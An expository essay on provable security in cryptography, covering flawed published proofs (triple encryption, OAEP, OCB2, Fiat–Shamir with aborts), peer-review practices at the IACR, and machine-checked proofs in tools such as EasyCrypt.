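The main result of the 2006 paper concerns triple encryption, whose security had been an open problem for decades. DES keys have only 56 bits, and banks and others wanted more security without a new cipher. Encrypting twice with two independent keys hardly helps, because of the meet-in-the-middle attack. An attacker who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext encrypts the plaintext under all 2⁵⁶ keys, decrypts the ciphertext under all 2⁵⁶ keys, and looks for a value that appears on both lists. A few more known pairs eliminate the matches that arise by chance. This takes about 2⁵⁷ cipher computations, not the 2¹¹² needed to try every pair of keys. Triple encryption is therefore the shortest cascade that could be much stronger than single encryption. Triple DES became the widely used standard, but nobody had proved that it was stronger.

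Bellare and Rogaway worked in the ideal-cipher model, which does for block ciphers what the random oracle model does for hash functions. The cipher is a collection of independent random permutations, one for each key, and the adversary can evaluate them in either direction only by querying an oracle. It also has access to a permutation T and its inverse. T is either the triple encryption under three secret random keys or an unrelated random permutation, and the adversary has to tell which. Only queries count, so its computing power is unlimited. For key length k and block length n, an adversary that makes q queries has an advantage of at most

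4α · q²/2³ᵏ + 10.7 · (q/2^(k+n/2))^(2/3) + 12/2ᵏ,

where α is the larger of 2n + k and 2e · 2^(k−n), and e ≈ 2.718. For DES, k = 56 and n = 64, so α is 184. At 2^78.5 queries the first term is about 0.36 and the second about 0.13, for a total of just under one half.

| Scheme, with DES sizes | Queries needed for an advantage of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Single encryption | 2⁵⁵ |
| Double encryption | 2^55.5 |
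| Triple encryption | more than 2^78.5 |

As with a random oracle, the theorem covers only black-box attacks, not ones that exploit the internal structure of DES.

The proof starts by changing the order of the random choices. The game originally chose three permutations and let T be their composition. Now it chooses T first and defines the permutation under the third key as whatever makes the three compose to T, which leaves the probabilities the same. The proof can then fix T as the permutation S that gives the adversary the greatest advantage, and drop the adversary's access to T, since S can be part of the adversary's own code. The adversary now has to tell three independent permutations from three that are linked through S. To notice the link, it has to follow a block through all three secret keys, from P to Q, from Q to R, and then on from R. Bellare and Rogaway call the path from P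 to R a 2-chain, and the games set a flag when the adversary extends one.

The adversary doesn't know the keys, so it can only extend such a chain by luck. The first term of the bound comes from counting the chains that q queries can form and dividing by the number of possible key triples. The second term comes from the small difference that remains between linked and unlinked permutations when no chain is complete. The last term accounts for the chance that some of the keys are equal.

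### Two errors in the proof

In 2009, Gaži and Maurer's *Cascade Encryption Revisited* reported two errors in this proof. One was in the game that bounds the probability of completing a chain. That game tests only whether the adversary has followed a block under the three keys in the order K₀, K₁, K₂. The main games also set their flag for the orders K₂, K₀, K₁ and K₁, K₂, K₀, so the calculation left out two thirds of the cases.

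The other error was harder to see. To simplify the problem, the proof uses a reduction that plays a smaller game with only three permutations. The reduction answers a query under the third key by asking its own oracle and then applying S. Both the small game and the large one have a flag called x2ch, for extending a 2-chain, and the proof wrongly treats the two flags as recording the same event. A path that is continuous in the small game may have a break in the large one, where the end of one piece leads to the start of the next only after applying the inverse of S. Gaži and Maurer call such a path a disconnected chain. Bellare and Rogaway had bounded the probability of continuous chains in the large game, but they needed to bound the probability of disconnected ones as well.

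Version 3.0 of the full paper corrected the order of the keys, but the problem with S remained in a different form. Gaži and Maurer described an adversary that makes three queries, applies the inverse of S once, and easily distinguishes two games that the proof needed to be close.

Their repaired proof also counts the disconnected chains. For three keys, the coefficient in the first term rises from 4 to 6, while a better argument cuts the second term by more than half. With the DES sizes, the repaired formula reaches one half at about 2^78.4 queries, so the original figure was almost exactly right. One error was in the calculation of a flag's probability, and the other was in a reduction that connects two pairs of games. Neither was in a use of the Fundamental Lemma, and comparing program texts doesn't help in either place.

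Instead of using code, Gaži and Maurer describe each system only by the probabilities of its answers, given the earlier queries and answers, to make the main line of reasoning easy to follow. They also generalised the Fundamental Lemma to systems that are similar but not identical before the bad event. The distinguishing advantage is then at most the probability of the event plus the advantage in distinguishing versions of the two systems that stop answering once it happens. With this they showed that a cascade of five DES encryptions is secure up to about 2⁸³ queries, which partly answered a question that Bellare and Rogaway had left open. The best attack on triple DES that Bellare and Rogaway knew of needed about 2⁹⁰ queries. Mennink and Preneel's *Triple and Quadruple Encryption* (2014) closed the gap between attack and proof for triple encryption by improving both.

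### The warning about rigour and the spread of the style

Bellare and Rogaway wanted to do more than prove one theorem. Their best-known claim, quoted at the start of a 2009 *CertiCrypt* talk by Zanella, Barthe and colleagues, is that "many proofs in cryptography have become essentially unverifiable". They added that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor". Shai Halevi agreed that there was a problem, writing that "We generate more proofs than we carefully verify" and that some published proofs are wrong as a result. He proposed software to help write and check game-based proofs. Bellare and Rogaway supported the idea and said that the possibility of such tools had always been one of their reasons for writing games as code.

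The style spread quickly. Gaži and Maurer list several papers from the next few years that rely on the Fundamental Lemma. *Pseudorandom Functions*, a chapter of Bellare and Rogaway's course notes, defines the security of a block cipher with two short programs, so students see the definition and the proof technique in the same notation. Textbooks by Katz and Lindell, by Mike Rosulek, and by Boneh and Shoup teach game-based proofs. Later papers took the lemma beyond its original setting. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) applies it to protecting running software. *Quantum Lazy Sampling and Game-Playing Proofs for Quantum Indifferentiability* (2019) adapts it to adversaries that can query an oracle on many inputs in superposition, which means a game cannot simply keep a table of their queries.

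Complaints about security proofs continued. *Tools for proofs* (2017), a post on the blog of Bristol's cryptography group, describes them as "dangerous and ugly beasts" that readers rarely see, because authors promise them for a future full version or print only a sketch. Bellare and Rogaway's own conference paper states the Fundamental Lemma without proving it. *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) still calls manual game-based proofs notoriously error-prone and often subtly incomplete, although it promotes a software alternative.

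Writing the games out also gives readers more to check. The triple-encryption proof prints seventeen games in five figures and describes one more without printing it. Some neighbouring games differ by a single line and take seconds to compare, but others have almost no text in common. One game chooses two random permutations at the start and computes a third from them. The next chooses values only when the adversary asks for them, and fixes a whole triangle of related values at a time. The two behave identically, but confirming this requires showing that the second game also produces each of the (2ⁿ!)² possible pairs of permutations with equal probability. A referee who skims the code and assumes that successive games are equivalent has left a step of the proof unchecked.

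## What referees ask for and which errors they miss

No general IACR rule requires anyone to check all of a proof with seventeen games. The two-page reviewer guidelines in IACR (2011) cover confidentiality, conflicts of interest, polite language and plagiarism. They tell reviewers to judge a submission "foremost on its overall quality" and do not mention proofs.

### Written rules and custom

IACR (2023) gives the program chairs of its conferences, including Crypto, Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt, a list of criteria for judging papers: novelty, interest to experts, correctness, completeness and clarity, quality of presentation, and whether the paper opens new directions. The technical part should be correct, but a few minor errors that the authors can fix are not enough to reject an interesting paper. None of the criteria requires a paper that claims a scheme is secure to prove it.

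A submission may have at most 30 pages, plus any amount of supplementary material, which reviewers do not have to read. Chairs of the three general conferences need an IACR officer's agreement to change these rules. The guidelines require a submission to be "intelligible and complete" without the supplement, but they do not specify whether a paper with its main proof in the supplement is complete.

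Smaller conferences have settled this question in different ways. The *Call for papers and submission instructions* for SAC 2026, which is held in cooperation with the IACR, forbids authors to defer proofs of their main results to supplementary material. At PQCrypto 2026, a conference on encryption and signatures that should withstand quantum computers, reviewers need not read appendices or additional files, and the organisers give "long machine proofs" as an example of such files. IACR's advice page for authors at Crypto 2011 suggested that anyone short of space should hint at the proofs in the body and put the details in an appendix, but warned that long appendices probably would not be read. Rogaway last revised that page six years after he and Bellare warned that many proofs had become unverifiable.

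The review form for Eurocrypt 2021, written by Anne Canteaut and François-Xavier Standaert, comes closest to a written standard. The conference used it again the next year with small changes. Reviewers must say whether technical flaws affect the correctness of the claims and whether the paper lacks details needed to verify the contribution. Fundamental errors lead to a "strong reject", and missing details can lead to a "weak reject". The author therefore has to convince the reviewer, who can recommend rejection because a proof is hard to follow, without finding a mistake in it. At the middle of the form's three confidence levels, the reviewer is quite confident but could not check many of the details. At the highest, the reviewer knows the area and has studied the paper "in sufficient detail". Reviewers can choose either level without having checked the proof line by line.

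Reviews show more of the standard than the rules do. *Research & Writing* (Guo, 2025), a set of slides by a cryptographer who has served on IACR program committees, gives sample referee comments. One referee asks why a certain output is a valid forgery against the scheme, because the proof of a lemma doesn't explain it. Another points out that the adversary in the security model must make all its queries in advance, although the paper later lets it choose them adaptively. Others complain that a security definition is not formal, or that the paper lacks rigorous definitions and proofs altogether. All these referees assume that a paper should contain a precise game and a reduction.

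Koblitz and Menezes, both critics of common practice in provable security, write in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) that anyone who proposes a new protocol without a proof should expect sharp criticism and rejection. The demand for a proof is therefore a custom that referees enforce because they share it. The written rules mostly concern the number of pages, the number of referees and the parts of a paper that referees may skip.

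### Hours per paper

IACR recommends that each program committee member review 15 to 25 submissions, and it tells chairs to warn members that the job takes at least two to three full weeks. With a 40-hour week, that is between three and eight hours per paper, including discussion among reviewers and the authors' replies. Members may pass papers to outside reviewers but remain responsible for the result. Each submission should have at least three reviewers, including at least one expert and one relative outsider to the subject. Papers by committee members usually get five or six.

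A referee can easily check the ElGamal reduction in a few hours, but Guo observes that research now often needs several contributions and produces 60-page papers. Crypto 2025 had 643 submissions, so three reviews for each would have required 1,929 in total.

Koblitz and Menezes attribute the missed errors mainly to how the field publishes and reviews papers. Researchers need many publications, and most of these appear at conferences with strict deadlines, so authors and reviewers rush. The proofs are usually in an appendix. Careful reviewing earns no prestige, so most people put their own work ahead of reading other people's "long, turgid, notation-laden security reductions". Koblitz and Menezes add that journal editors struggle to find referees willing to write a detailed report.

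The volume of work in cryptography has grown. Authors usually post their papers on the Cryptology ePrint Archive, a preprint server run by the IACR. The archive received fewer than four papers a week in 2002 and about 24 a week in 2018 (1,251 in total). Cryptology ePrint Archive's *All papers in 2026* (2026) listed 2,668 by early October, about 67 a week.

At Eurocrypt in May 2025, the IACR's board discussed complaints from members of the Crypto 2025 committee that they could not review some papers thoroughly before the deadline. According to the minutes (IACR, 2025), some thought a conference should demand full verification, while others preferred speed and would leave deeper analysis to journals. Bart Preneel proposed publishing only the part of a paper that referees have reviewed, meaning the part within the page limit. The board did not adopt this rule, and Michel Abdalla, then president,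 noted that program chairs have the last word. The board also discussed moving to a journal that would review papers for all three general conferences, with more time for long ones.

### OAEP: a gap that lasted seven years

OAEP shows what kind of error can survive in a short proof that many people have read. It prepares a message for encryption with a trapdoor permutation f, a reversible trapdoor function such as RSA. The sender appends a block of k zeros to the message m, picks a random string r, and computes

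s = (m ‖ 0…0) XOR G(r),
t = r XOR H(s),

where ‖ joins two strings and G and H are hash functions. The ciphertext is f(s ‖ t). The receiver inverts f, computes r = t XOR H(s), and then s XOR G(r). If the result does not end in k zeros, the receiver rejects the ciphertext.

Bellare and Rogaway presented OAEP in 1994 with a proof in the random oracle model. OAEP appends k zeros to the message before masking it with G(r), to stop decryption queries from helping an adversary. If an adversary builds a ciphertext without having queried G at the right r, then G(r) is a fresh random string, so the last k bits of the unmasked message are zeros with probability only 1/2ᵏ. Any adversary that submits a valid ciphertext has therefore almost certainly queried G at r. The reduction answers those queries itself, so it can find r on its list of queries and decrypt without the private key.

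The argument is correct for ciphertexts that an adversary builds from scratch. In the IND-CCA game, however, the adversary also holds the challenge ciphertext, which the challenger made using G(r). If the adversary can turn the challenge into a different ciphertext with the same r, the new one can be valid even though the adversary has never queried G on r, so the reduction finds no matching entry on its list.

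In 2001 Shoup showed that this can happen. Suppose f(s ‖ t) = s ‖ g(t), so that f hides only t. Suppose also that g is hard to invert, but anyone who has g(t) and a string D can compute g(t XOR D). Then f is hard to invert, because inverting it requires inverting g. But the adversary wins as follows.

1. It receives the challenge s* ‖ g(t*), which encrypts M_b.
2. It picks a non-zero string Δ as long as the message and sets s = s* XOR (Δ ‖ 0…0).
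3. It computes D = H(s*) XOR H(s), and from g(t*) it computes g(t* XOR D).
4. It requests the decryption of s ‖ g(t* XOR D).

The receiver computes t* XOR D XOR H(s), which equals t* XOR H(s*), the r used in the challenge. XORing s with G(r) gives (M_b XOR Δ) ‖ 0…0. The zeros are in place, so the receiver accepts and returns M_b XOR Δ. This reveals M_b, so the adversary's advantage is 1.

Nobody has a practical function g with this property. Shoup showed that one exists relative to a suitable oracle, which rules out any reduction that treats f as a black box and assumes only that f is hard to invert. The theorem people believed they had therefore could not be proved by the usual means, though RSA-OAEP, the version in use, had no known attack of this kind.

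Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern repaired the RSA version in the same year. RSA differs from Shoup's example because recovering s alone is as hard as inverting RSA. Multiplying an RSA ciphertext by aᵉ multiplies the hidden number by a, so an algorithm that finds s can run on two related ciphertexts, and the two answers together determine the whole number. Both runs must succeed, so an adversary with advantage ε yields a solver whose success probability is roughly ε². An advantage of one in a million gives a success probability of about one in a trillion.

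Stern and Pointcheval later wrote, with John Malone-Lee and Nigel Smart, that people had overlooked that proofs "also need time to be validated through public discussion". Seven years had passed, during which OAEP had become part of a widely used RSA standard.

### OCB2: a proof for a broken scheme

Rogaway published OCB2 at Asiacrypt in December 2004. It encrypts and authenticates a message at the same time, with little more than one block cipher call per block. ISO, the international standards body, adopted it in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge a ciphertext after seeing a single encrypted message.

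The sender uses a nonce N, a value that never repeats, and computes L = E_K(N). It then masks the cipher's inputs with multiples of L. The multiplication takes place in a finite field where addition is XOR, so 6L = 4L XOR 2L. Write E for E_K and ℓ for the block that represents a length of 128 bits. For a message of two full blocks M₁ and M₂, the sender computes

C₁ = 2L XOR E(M₁ XOR 2L),
C₂ = M₂ XOR E(ℓ XOR 4L),

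and a tag. For a message of one full block M₁, the last-block rule applies to that block, so

C₁ = M₁ XOR E(ℓ XOR 2L), and the tag is E(M₁ XOR 6L).

The attacker requests the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is ℓ and whose second block M₂ can be anything. It then submits a forgery with the same N, the single ciphertext block C₁ XOR ℓ, and the tag M₂ XOR C₂.

1. Because M₁ was ℓ, the value E(ℓ XOR 2L) equals C₁ XOR 2L.
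2. The decrypted block is therefore C₁ XOR ℓ XOR C₁ XOR 2L, which is ℓ XOR 2L.
3. The correct tag for this block is E(ℓ XOR 2L XOR 6L), which is E(ℓ XOR 4L).
4. This is the value that masked M₂, so it equals M₂ XOR C₂, the tag that the attacker submitted.

The forgery always succeeds, whatever the cipher. Within weeks other researchers had extended the attack to reading encrypted messages.

The proof treats each masked call to the cipher as a separate random permutation. A theorem justifies this for calls that mask only the input and calls that mask both input and output, provided that nobody uses the same mask for both kinds. The attack breaks this condition because OCB2 uses the mask 2L for an ordinary first block in the two-block message and for the last block in the one-block forgery. The first call returns E(ℓ XOR 2L) XOR 2L and the second returns E(ℓ XOR 2L), so XORing the two outputs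 gives the secret 2L. The 2004 proof applied the theorem without showing that the condition held. A referee could have found this by comparing the masks used for encrypting a long message with those for decrypting a shorter one. Rogaway's earlier and later versions of OCB choose their masks differently, and the attack does not apply to them.

### Errors outside the written proof

A proof can also fail because of an unstated assumption. In 1998, Bellare, Juan Garay and Tal Rabin proposed checking many RSA signatures at once by multiplying them together, raising the product to the power e, and comparing the result with the product of the message hashes. Their proof assumed that the messages were all different, but their definition did not require it. With e = 3, an attacker can take a genuine pair (M, s), replace s by h(M′) · s, where h is the hash function, and add three copies of the pair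 (M′, 1). Both sides of the equation gain the factor h(M′)³, so the check succeeds even though nobody signed M′.

They also proposed a batch test for a variant of DSA, another signature scheme, but left out the proof, saying that the same techniques would work and that they had omitted details "due to page limits". The test did not check whether part of each signature belonged to the right group, and Colin Boyd and Chris Pavlovski used the missing check to break it.

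In the Bluetooth case, a referee would have had to compare the proof with the Bluetooth specification, not just check it line by line, to find the problem. Two pairing devices exchange points on an elliptic curve and derive a shared key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for this procedure. In his version the six-digit number depends on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol it depends only on the x-coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attacker who sits between the devices and replaces both y-coordinates with 0. The displays still match, and with probability ¼ both devices end up with a key that the attacker knows.

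### Ten flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes list ten prominent proofs that turned out to contain errors. Each interval below runs from a proof's publication to the paper that exposed its error.

| Subject of the proof | Published | Error exposed | Years | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 | 7 | General theorem fell; RSA version has a looser proof |
| Limit on how tight a proof for RSA-FDH can be | 2002 | 2012 | 10 | A tight proof appeared, from a stronger assumption |
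| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | Repaired, with a looser bound |
| GCM | 2004 | 2012 | 8 | Repaired, with a looser bound for some nonce lengths |
| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 | 2 | Some versions were insecure |
| CBC-MAC and a variant, EMAC | 2005–2006 | 2016 | 10–11 | Variant repaired; looser bound for CBC-MAC |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Repaired, with almost the same bound |
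| XLS, a way to encrypt messages of odd lengths | 2007 | 2014 | 7 | Completely insecure; withdrawn |
| XCB, a method for encrypting disks | 2007 | 2015 | 8 | Insecure for some message lengths |
| Building an ideal cipher from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 | 3 | A 14-round construction replaced the 6-round one |

The median interval is seven years, and OCB2, which Koblitz and Menezes discuss separately, took fourteen. Two entries concern schemes whose bounds were discussed earlier. The GCM error affects only nonces that are not 96 bits long, so it does not affect TLS, which uses 96-bit nonces. The CBC-MAC error was in a 2005 attempt to reduce the factor m² in the older bound, and the older bound still stands.

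Most of these results survived in a weaker form. But in HMQV, XLS and XCB, the error hid a real security flaw. HMQV is a variant of an older protocol, MQV. HMQV's designer dropped a check on public keys because his proof did not seem to need it. MQV's designers had included that check to stop a known attack, and the attack worked against some versions of HMQV.

Koblitz and Menezes count seven of the ten papers as having appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt. The identity-based encryption paper appeared at Crypto 2001 and in a journal in 2003, and the referees for both missed an error in its proof that David Galindo later found.

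The list is weak evidence of how often referees fail, because nobody knows how many published proofs are correct or how many errors referees catch before publication. IACR tells its chairs that interesting submissions often have small flaws and suggests contacting the authors to see whether a correction is easy. Errors corrected this way don't appear in lists like this one. The list also omits some published errors. Koblitz and Menezes add 35 more types of scheme with flawed proofs. One is a method for security chips to prove they are genuine without identifying themselves. Several successive papers on it had errors, while manufacturers sold more than 500 million of the chips.

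Finding errors after publication also depends on a few people. Koblitz and Menezes nominate Mridul Nandi of the Indian Statistical Institute, who exposed the XLS error, as the field's most prolific finder of flaws. He and his co-authors found mistakes in more than ten proofs. Some were easy to repair, others led to attacks that contradicted the claimed bound, and two schemes were completely broken. Bernstein (2019) hoped that the lists of such errors would end "the delusion that provable-security failures are isolated mistakes".

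### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

The dispute over what such errors mean predates the lists. Koblitz and Menezes argued in "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", posted in 2004, that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing and misleading papers. The *Journal of Cryptology* published the paper in 2007, in an issue that opened with a note by its editor, Ueli Maurer.

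They object partly to the word "proof", which most people take to mean complete certainty and which also suggests something so technical that only a few specialists need to read it. They prefer "argument", which suggests something a well-educated outsider can try to follow and question. They worry that practitioners will assume a proven scheme is secure in practice, and that researchers will stop looking for attacks on it.

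They accept that proofs force authors to be precise, rule out whole classes of attack, and can reveal a weakness when a reduction fails. They also cite Brian Snow, formerly of the US National Security Agency, who pointed out that proofs help attackers by showing them which approaches not to waste time on. Their main demand is consistency. Those who call proofs the only firm guarantee can't treat an error in a proof as unimportant, and everyone should assume that a scheme with a flawed proof is insecure until someone shows otherwise.

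Goldreich holds that rigorous proof turned cryptography from an art into a science, and that anything less is only a heuristic. In "On Post-Modern Cryptography", his reply to Koblitz and Menezes, he attributed their criticism to philosophical errors and misconceptions about what theoretical research in the field had achieved. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to dismiss cryptographic proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes later quoted him with approval.

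Damgård took a position between them in the paper cited earlier for his views on assumptions and random oracles. He defended reductions because failed attacks on RSA had given no indication that Bleichenbacher would find a way around it. He also thought that theoreticians and practitioners both overlook what a security theorem does and does not imply, and would benefit from thinking about it more deliberately.

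The errors support parts of both cases. The Bluetooth and XLS proofs gave unwarranted assurance about the schemes, which is the harm that Koblitz and Menezes describe. But other researchers exposed nine of the ten errors in their table (Menezes exposed the one in HMQV), and all of them had a written definition and proof in which to find a specific error. Shoup could point to the sentence in the OAEP argument that fails once the adversary holds the challenge. He could not have done this if the only evidence for OAEP had been that many experts had tried and failed to break it.

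### Papers written by AI

Editors of the ePrint Archive do not referee papers in detail. At a board meeting on 9 October 2025, members heard that the editors had rejected half of the submissions in the latest round because AI had produced them (IACR, 2025). Such papers were also becoming harder to recognise at a glance, so each one took more of the editors' time.

The board had first taken up the subject that May, when Abdalla agreed to draft a policy. In October members discussed making authors disclose any substantial use of AI, requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established researcher before posting, and opening a separate section for AI-generated papers. They thought reviewers could use language models to summarise papers and polish drafts, but warned against sending confidential submissions to outside services and said a human expert must still make the final judgement.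 The board did not adopt a policy at the meeting, but it concluded that any policy should hold human authors accountable for everything in their papers, including the parts a machine wrote.

Another preprint server, arXiv, which serves physics, mathematics and computer science, has gone further. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The evidence must be incontrovertible, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers.

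A wrong proof with real references leaves no such evidence. The IACR board recognised this difficulty and concluded that rules about the quality of submissions are easier to enforce than rules about their origin. If a paper's main claim is a theorem, judging its quality includes checking the proof, but in May the board had not agreed whether conference referees should have to do that.

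## Proofs checked by computer

Games written as code are programs, so another program can compare them. Shai Halevi proposed software for this in 2005, explaining why it would be useful and how it might work, but did not build it. A year later, Blanchet and Pointcheval's *Automated Security Proofs with Sequences of Games* presented a working prover, now called CryptoVerif.

Automatic tools for analysing protocols already existed, but most relied on the Dolev–Yao model, in which encryption reveals nothing at all without the key. Cryptographers' reductions made more realistic assumptions, but people had to write and check them by hand. Blanchet and Pointcheval wanted automatic proofs under these more realistic assumptions.

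The example is full-domain hash, the signature scheme with the loose reduction. In the game, a test procedure receives the adversary's message and signature. If the signature is valid and the signer has not signed that message, the procedure runs a statement called "event forge". The prover rewrites the program step by step. Some rules only rename variables and leave the adversary's chance of winning unchanged. Others introduce an unlikely difference or hold only under a hardness assumption, and for each of these the prover records a bound on how much that chance can change. It stops when "event forge" no longer appears in the program. The adversary cannot win that last game, so its chance of winning the first is at most the sum of the recorded bounds. If the prover cannot find a proof, or finds one with a poor bound, the user can specify the main steps.

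CertiCrypt, which Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin presented in 2009, requires more work from the user but allows more freedom. It is built on Coq, a general proof assistant that checks every logical inference, and the user supplies the games and the reasons why neighbouring games are close. EasyCrypt, which largely the same group introduced in 2011, reasons about programs in a similar way but passes routine logical steps to automatic solvers.

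### How a checker verifies one hop

EasyCrypt verifies a hop by checking a proof that relates two programs. In the switching lemma, for example, games F and P both answer queries to a function Fn from a table T, and they differ only after the flag bad becomes true. The user first states a relation between the two programs' variables: either the tables are equal and bad is false in both, or bad is true in both. The proof then goes through the code.

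1. After Initialize, both tables are empty and bad is false, so the relation holds.
2. Suppose bad is still false and both programs receive the same x. Since the tables are equal, T[x] is undefined in one exactly when it is undefined in the other, so both programs take the same branch.
3. Both programs pick a random n-bit string. The two choices have the same distribution, so the proof can treat them as one choice that gives both programs the same y.
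4. If y is not yet in the table, both programs store and return it, and the tables stay equal. If y is already there, both programs set bad. The relation holds in either case.

The adversary's code is unknown, but the same adversary runs in both games and sees only what Fn returns, so a general rule extends the relation from single calls to the whole run. The adversary's outputs are equal unless bad is true, so the Fundamental Lemma applies. The user still has to prove a bound on the probability that bad is true, and EasyCrypt checks that proof separately.

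The random choices in step 3 do not have to be equal. Any one-to-one matching between equally likely values will do. Suppose one program returns y XOR M₀ and the other returns y XOR M₁, where each picks its own random y. The user matches each y in the first program with y XOR M₀ XOR M₁ in the second. The second program then returns

y XOR M₀ XOR M₁ XOR M₁ = y XOR M₀,

which is what the first one returns. This is the one-time pad argument that ends the encryption proof, and the checker only has to confirm that the matching is one-to-one and that the results are equal.

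### The gap in Fiat–Shamir with aborts

In 2022 NIST selected Dilithium, a lattice signature scheme, for its post-quantum standards. Several published proofs covered schemes of its type. *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium* (2023) reports a gap that Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found when they tried to formalize a variant of one of these proofs in EasyCrypt.

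In a Fiat–Shamir signature, the signer picks a first message w, hashes it with the message m to get a challenge c, and computes a response z. In many lattice schemes, publishing every response would gradually leak the secret key, so the signer discards some and starts again with a new w until z passes a test. Vadim Lyubashevsky introduced this method, called Fiat–Shamir with aborts.

The forger in the security game can request signatures, and the reduction has to supply them without the secret key. It does this by producing w, c and z together and then setting the random oracle's value H(w, m) to c. The proofs justified this with a hop from the real signing procedure to one that sets H afterwards:

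```
Sign(m):                        Trans(m):
    repeat:                         repeat:
        w ← new first message           w ← new first message
        c ← H(w, m)                     c ← random challenge
        z ← response to c               z ← response to c
    until z passes the test         until z passes the test
                                    H(w, m) ← c
    return (w, z)                   return (w, z)
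```

A forger that has already queried H at (w, m) could notice that the value has changed, but this is unlikely because w is hard to guess. The hop also changes the distribution of H, even if the forger has made no queries. Trans sets H only at successful attempts, so H contains slightly more accepted challenges than a truly random function would.

A toy scheme shows the bias. Suppose there are 100 possible first messages, each challenge is a single bit, and the signer aborts whenever the bit is 1. Sign never changes H, so on average 50 of the 100 hash values for m are 0. Trans sets one of them to 0 whatever it was before, which raises the average to 50.5. A forger that hashes m with each of the 100 first messages and counts the zeros therefore has a small advantage in distinguishing the two procedures. A real scheme has far too many first messages to hash them all, so the effect should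 be tiny, but a proof has to bound it.

Two well-known analyses had missed this effect. One was Lyubashevsky's 2012 paper, whose final bound was still correct because other steps were loose. The other was a Eurocrypt 2018 paper by Eike Kiltz, Lyubashevsky and Christian Schaffner, which missed it in the first hop of a theorem behind the Dilithium analysis. All three confirmed the gap, and nobody found a simple patch.

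A checker makes this gap hard to overlook. After a rejected attempt, the table for H has an entry for (w, m) in Sign but not in Trans. A user who states that the tables are equal unless bad is true can't prove it for these two programs, and has to find out which relation between them does hold.

Barbosa and colleagues claim that formal verification of any affected paper would have exposed the gap earlier. That is plausible, but machine checking was not the only way to find it. Devevey, Fallahpour and colleagues found the same gap independently and repaired it differently in *A Detailed Analysis of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts* (2023), eleven years after Lyubashevsky's paper.

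### The repair

The new proof places another procedure, Prog, between Sign and Trans. In every attempt, Prog picks a random challenge c and immediately sets H(w, m) to c, whether or not the attempt succeeds, so H has no bias towards accepted challenges.

Let p be an upper bound on the probability that an attempt fails, so a signature takes at most 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. Let γ be the highest probability that a new first message takes any particular value. The forger requests q_s signatures and makes q_h hash queries.

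| Hop | When the forger could notice | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign to Prog | Someone has already queried or set H at (w, m) | q_s · γ · ((q_s + 1)/(2(1 − p)²) + q_h/(1 − p)) |
| Prog to Trans | The forger later queries H at a w from a rejected attempt | q_s · q_h · γ/(1 − p) |
| Trans to a simulator without the secret key | The simulated signatures have a different distribution | 0 for Dilithium |

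The loss in the second hop comes from the chance that the forger queries a rejected first message. The signer makes at most q_s/(1 − p) attempts on average and never reveals the first messages it rejects, so each of the forger's q_h queries matches a particular rejected message with probability at most γ.

The first hop is harder, because no fixed number of attempts is certain to produce a signature. Barbosa and colleagues replace one attempt at a time, which takes infinitely many hops. The forger can notice the replacement of attempt j, counting from 0, only if the signer reaches that attempt, which happens with probability at most pʲ. The losses therefore shrink geometrically, and their sum is finite.

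In the smallest Dilithium parameter set, p is at most 49/64, or about 4.3 attempts per signature. For 2⁶⁴ signatures and 2¹²⁸ hash queries, Barbosa and colleagues take γ = 2⁻⁴⁰³ and allow a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁹ that key generation produces an unsuitable key. The hash-query terms add up to about

2 · 2⁶⁴ · 2¹²⁸ · 4.3 · 2⁻⁴⁰³ ≈ 2⁻²⁰⁸,

and the total loss is below 2⁻²⁰⁶. The Dilithium submission had given 2⁻²⁵⁴ for all parameter sets. Against a forger that can query the random oracle in quantum superposition, the new loss for the smallest set is as large as 2⁻⁵⁸. NIST's target for this set is the cost of finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function, which takes an estimated 2⁸⁶ quantum queries. Since the figure of 2⁻⁵⁸ already allows 2¹²⁸ queries, the target still holds. Lee (2023) told NIST's mailing list on 5 March that the parameters did not need to change, and urged other authors who had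 used the method to check their proofs.

The EasyCrypt proof is about 6,000 lines long, plus several thousand lines of general-purpose libraries. The first hop required a recent addition to EasyCrypt for reasoning about averages, because the bound depends on how many entries H has on average when an attempt begins. If the proof assumed the worst case for every earlier signature, the total loss would grow without limit as the number of attempts allowed per signature increased. The second hop looks much simpler on paper but was almost as long in EasyCrypt, because the forger can query a rejected w at any later time. The proof therefore uses a rewritten game that picks this w only after the forger has finished.

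The machine-checked theorem covers less than the full paper. It treats only classical forgers, because EasyCrypt could not yet handle the quantum proof, which exists only on paper. It describes a template of Dilithium that picks certain values at random, whereas the real scheme expands them from a short seed. EasyCrypt also did not check how long the reductions take, so the theorem has to name specific reductions, whose running times readers can judge by inspecting them. Stating only that some algorithm solves the hard problem would be worthless without a time limit, because an algorithm with unlimited time can always solve it.

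### The proof for Kyber

Kyber, which NIST standardized as ML-KEM in August 2024, lets two parties agree on a secret key. Its design starts with an IND-CPA secure encryption scheme and applies the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, a general method for making such a scheme IND-CCA secure. Decryption fails with a probability between 2⁻¹³⁹ and 2⁻¹⁷⁴, depending on the parameter set.

*Formally Verifying Kyber* (Almeida, Arranz Olmos et al., Crypto 2024) presents an EasyCrypt proof with explicit bounds for IND-CCA security and the probability of failure. The proof establishes both properties first for the basic encryption scheme and then for the transform, in the random oracle model. The theorems hold for any parameter set and are then applied to ML-KEM-768, one of the three sets in the standard. The scheme's security depends on a variant of Module-LWE, the learning with errors problem for matrices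 of polynomials.

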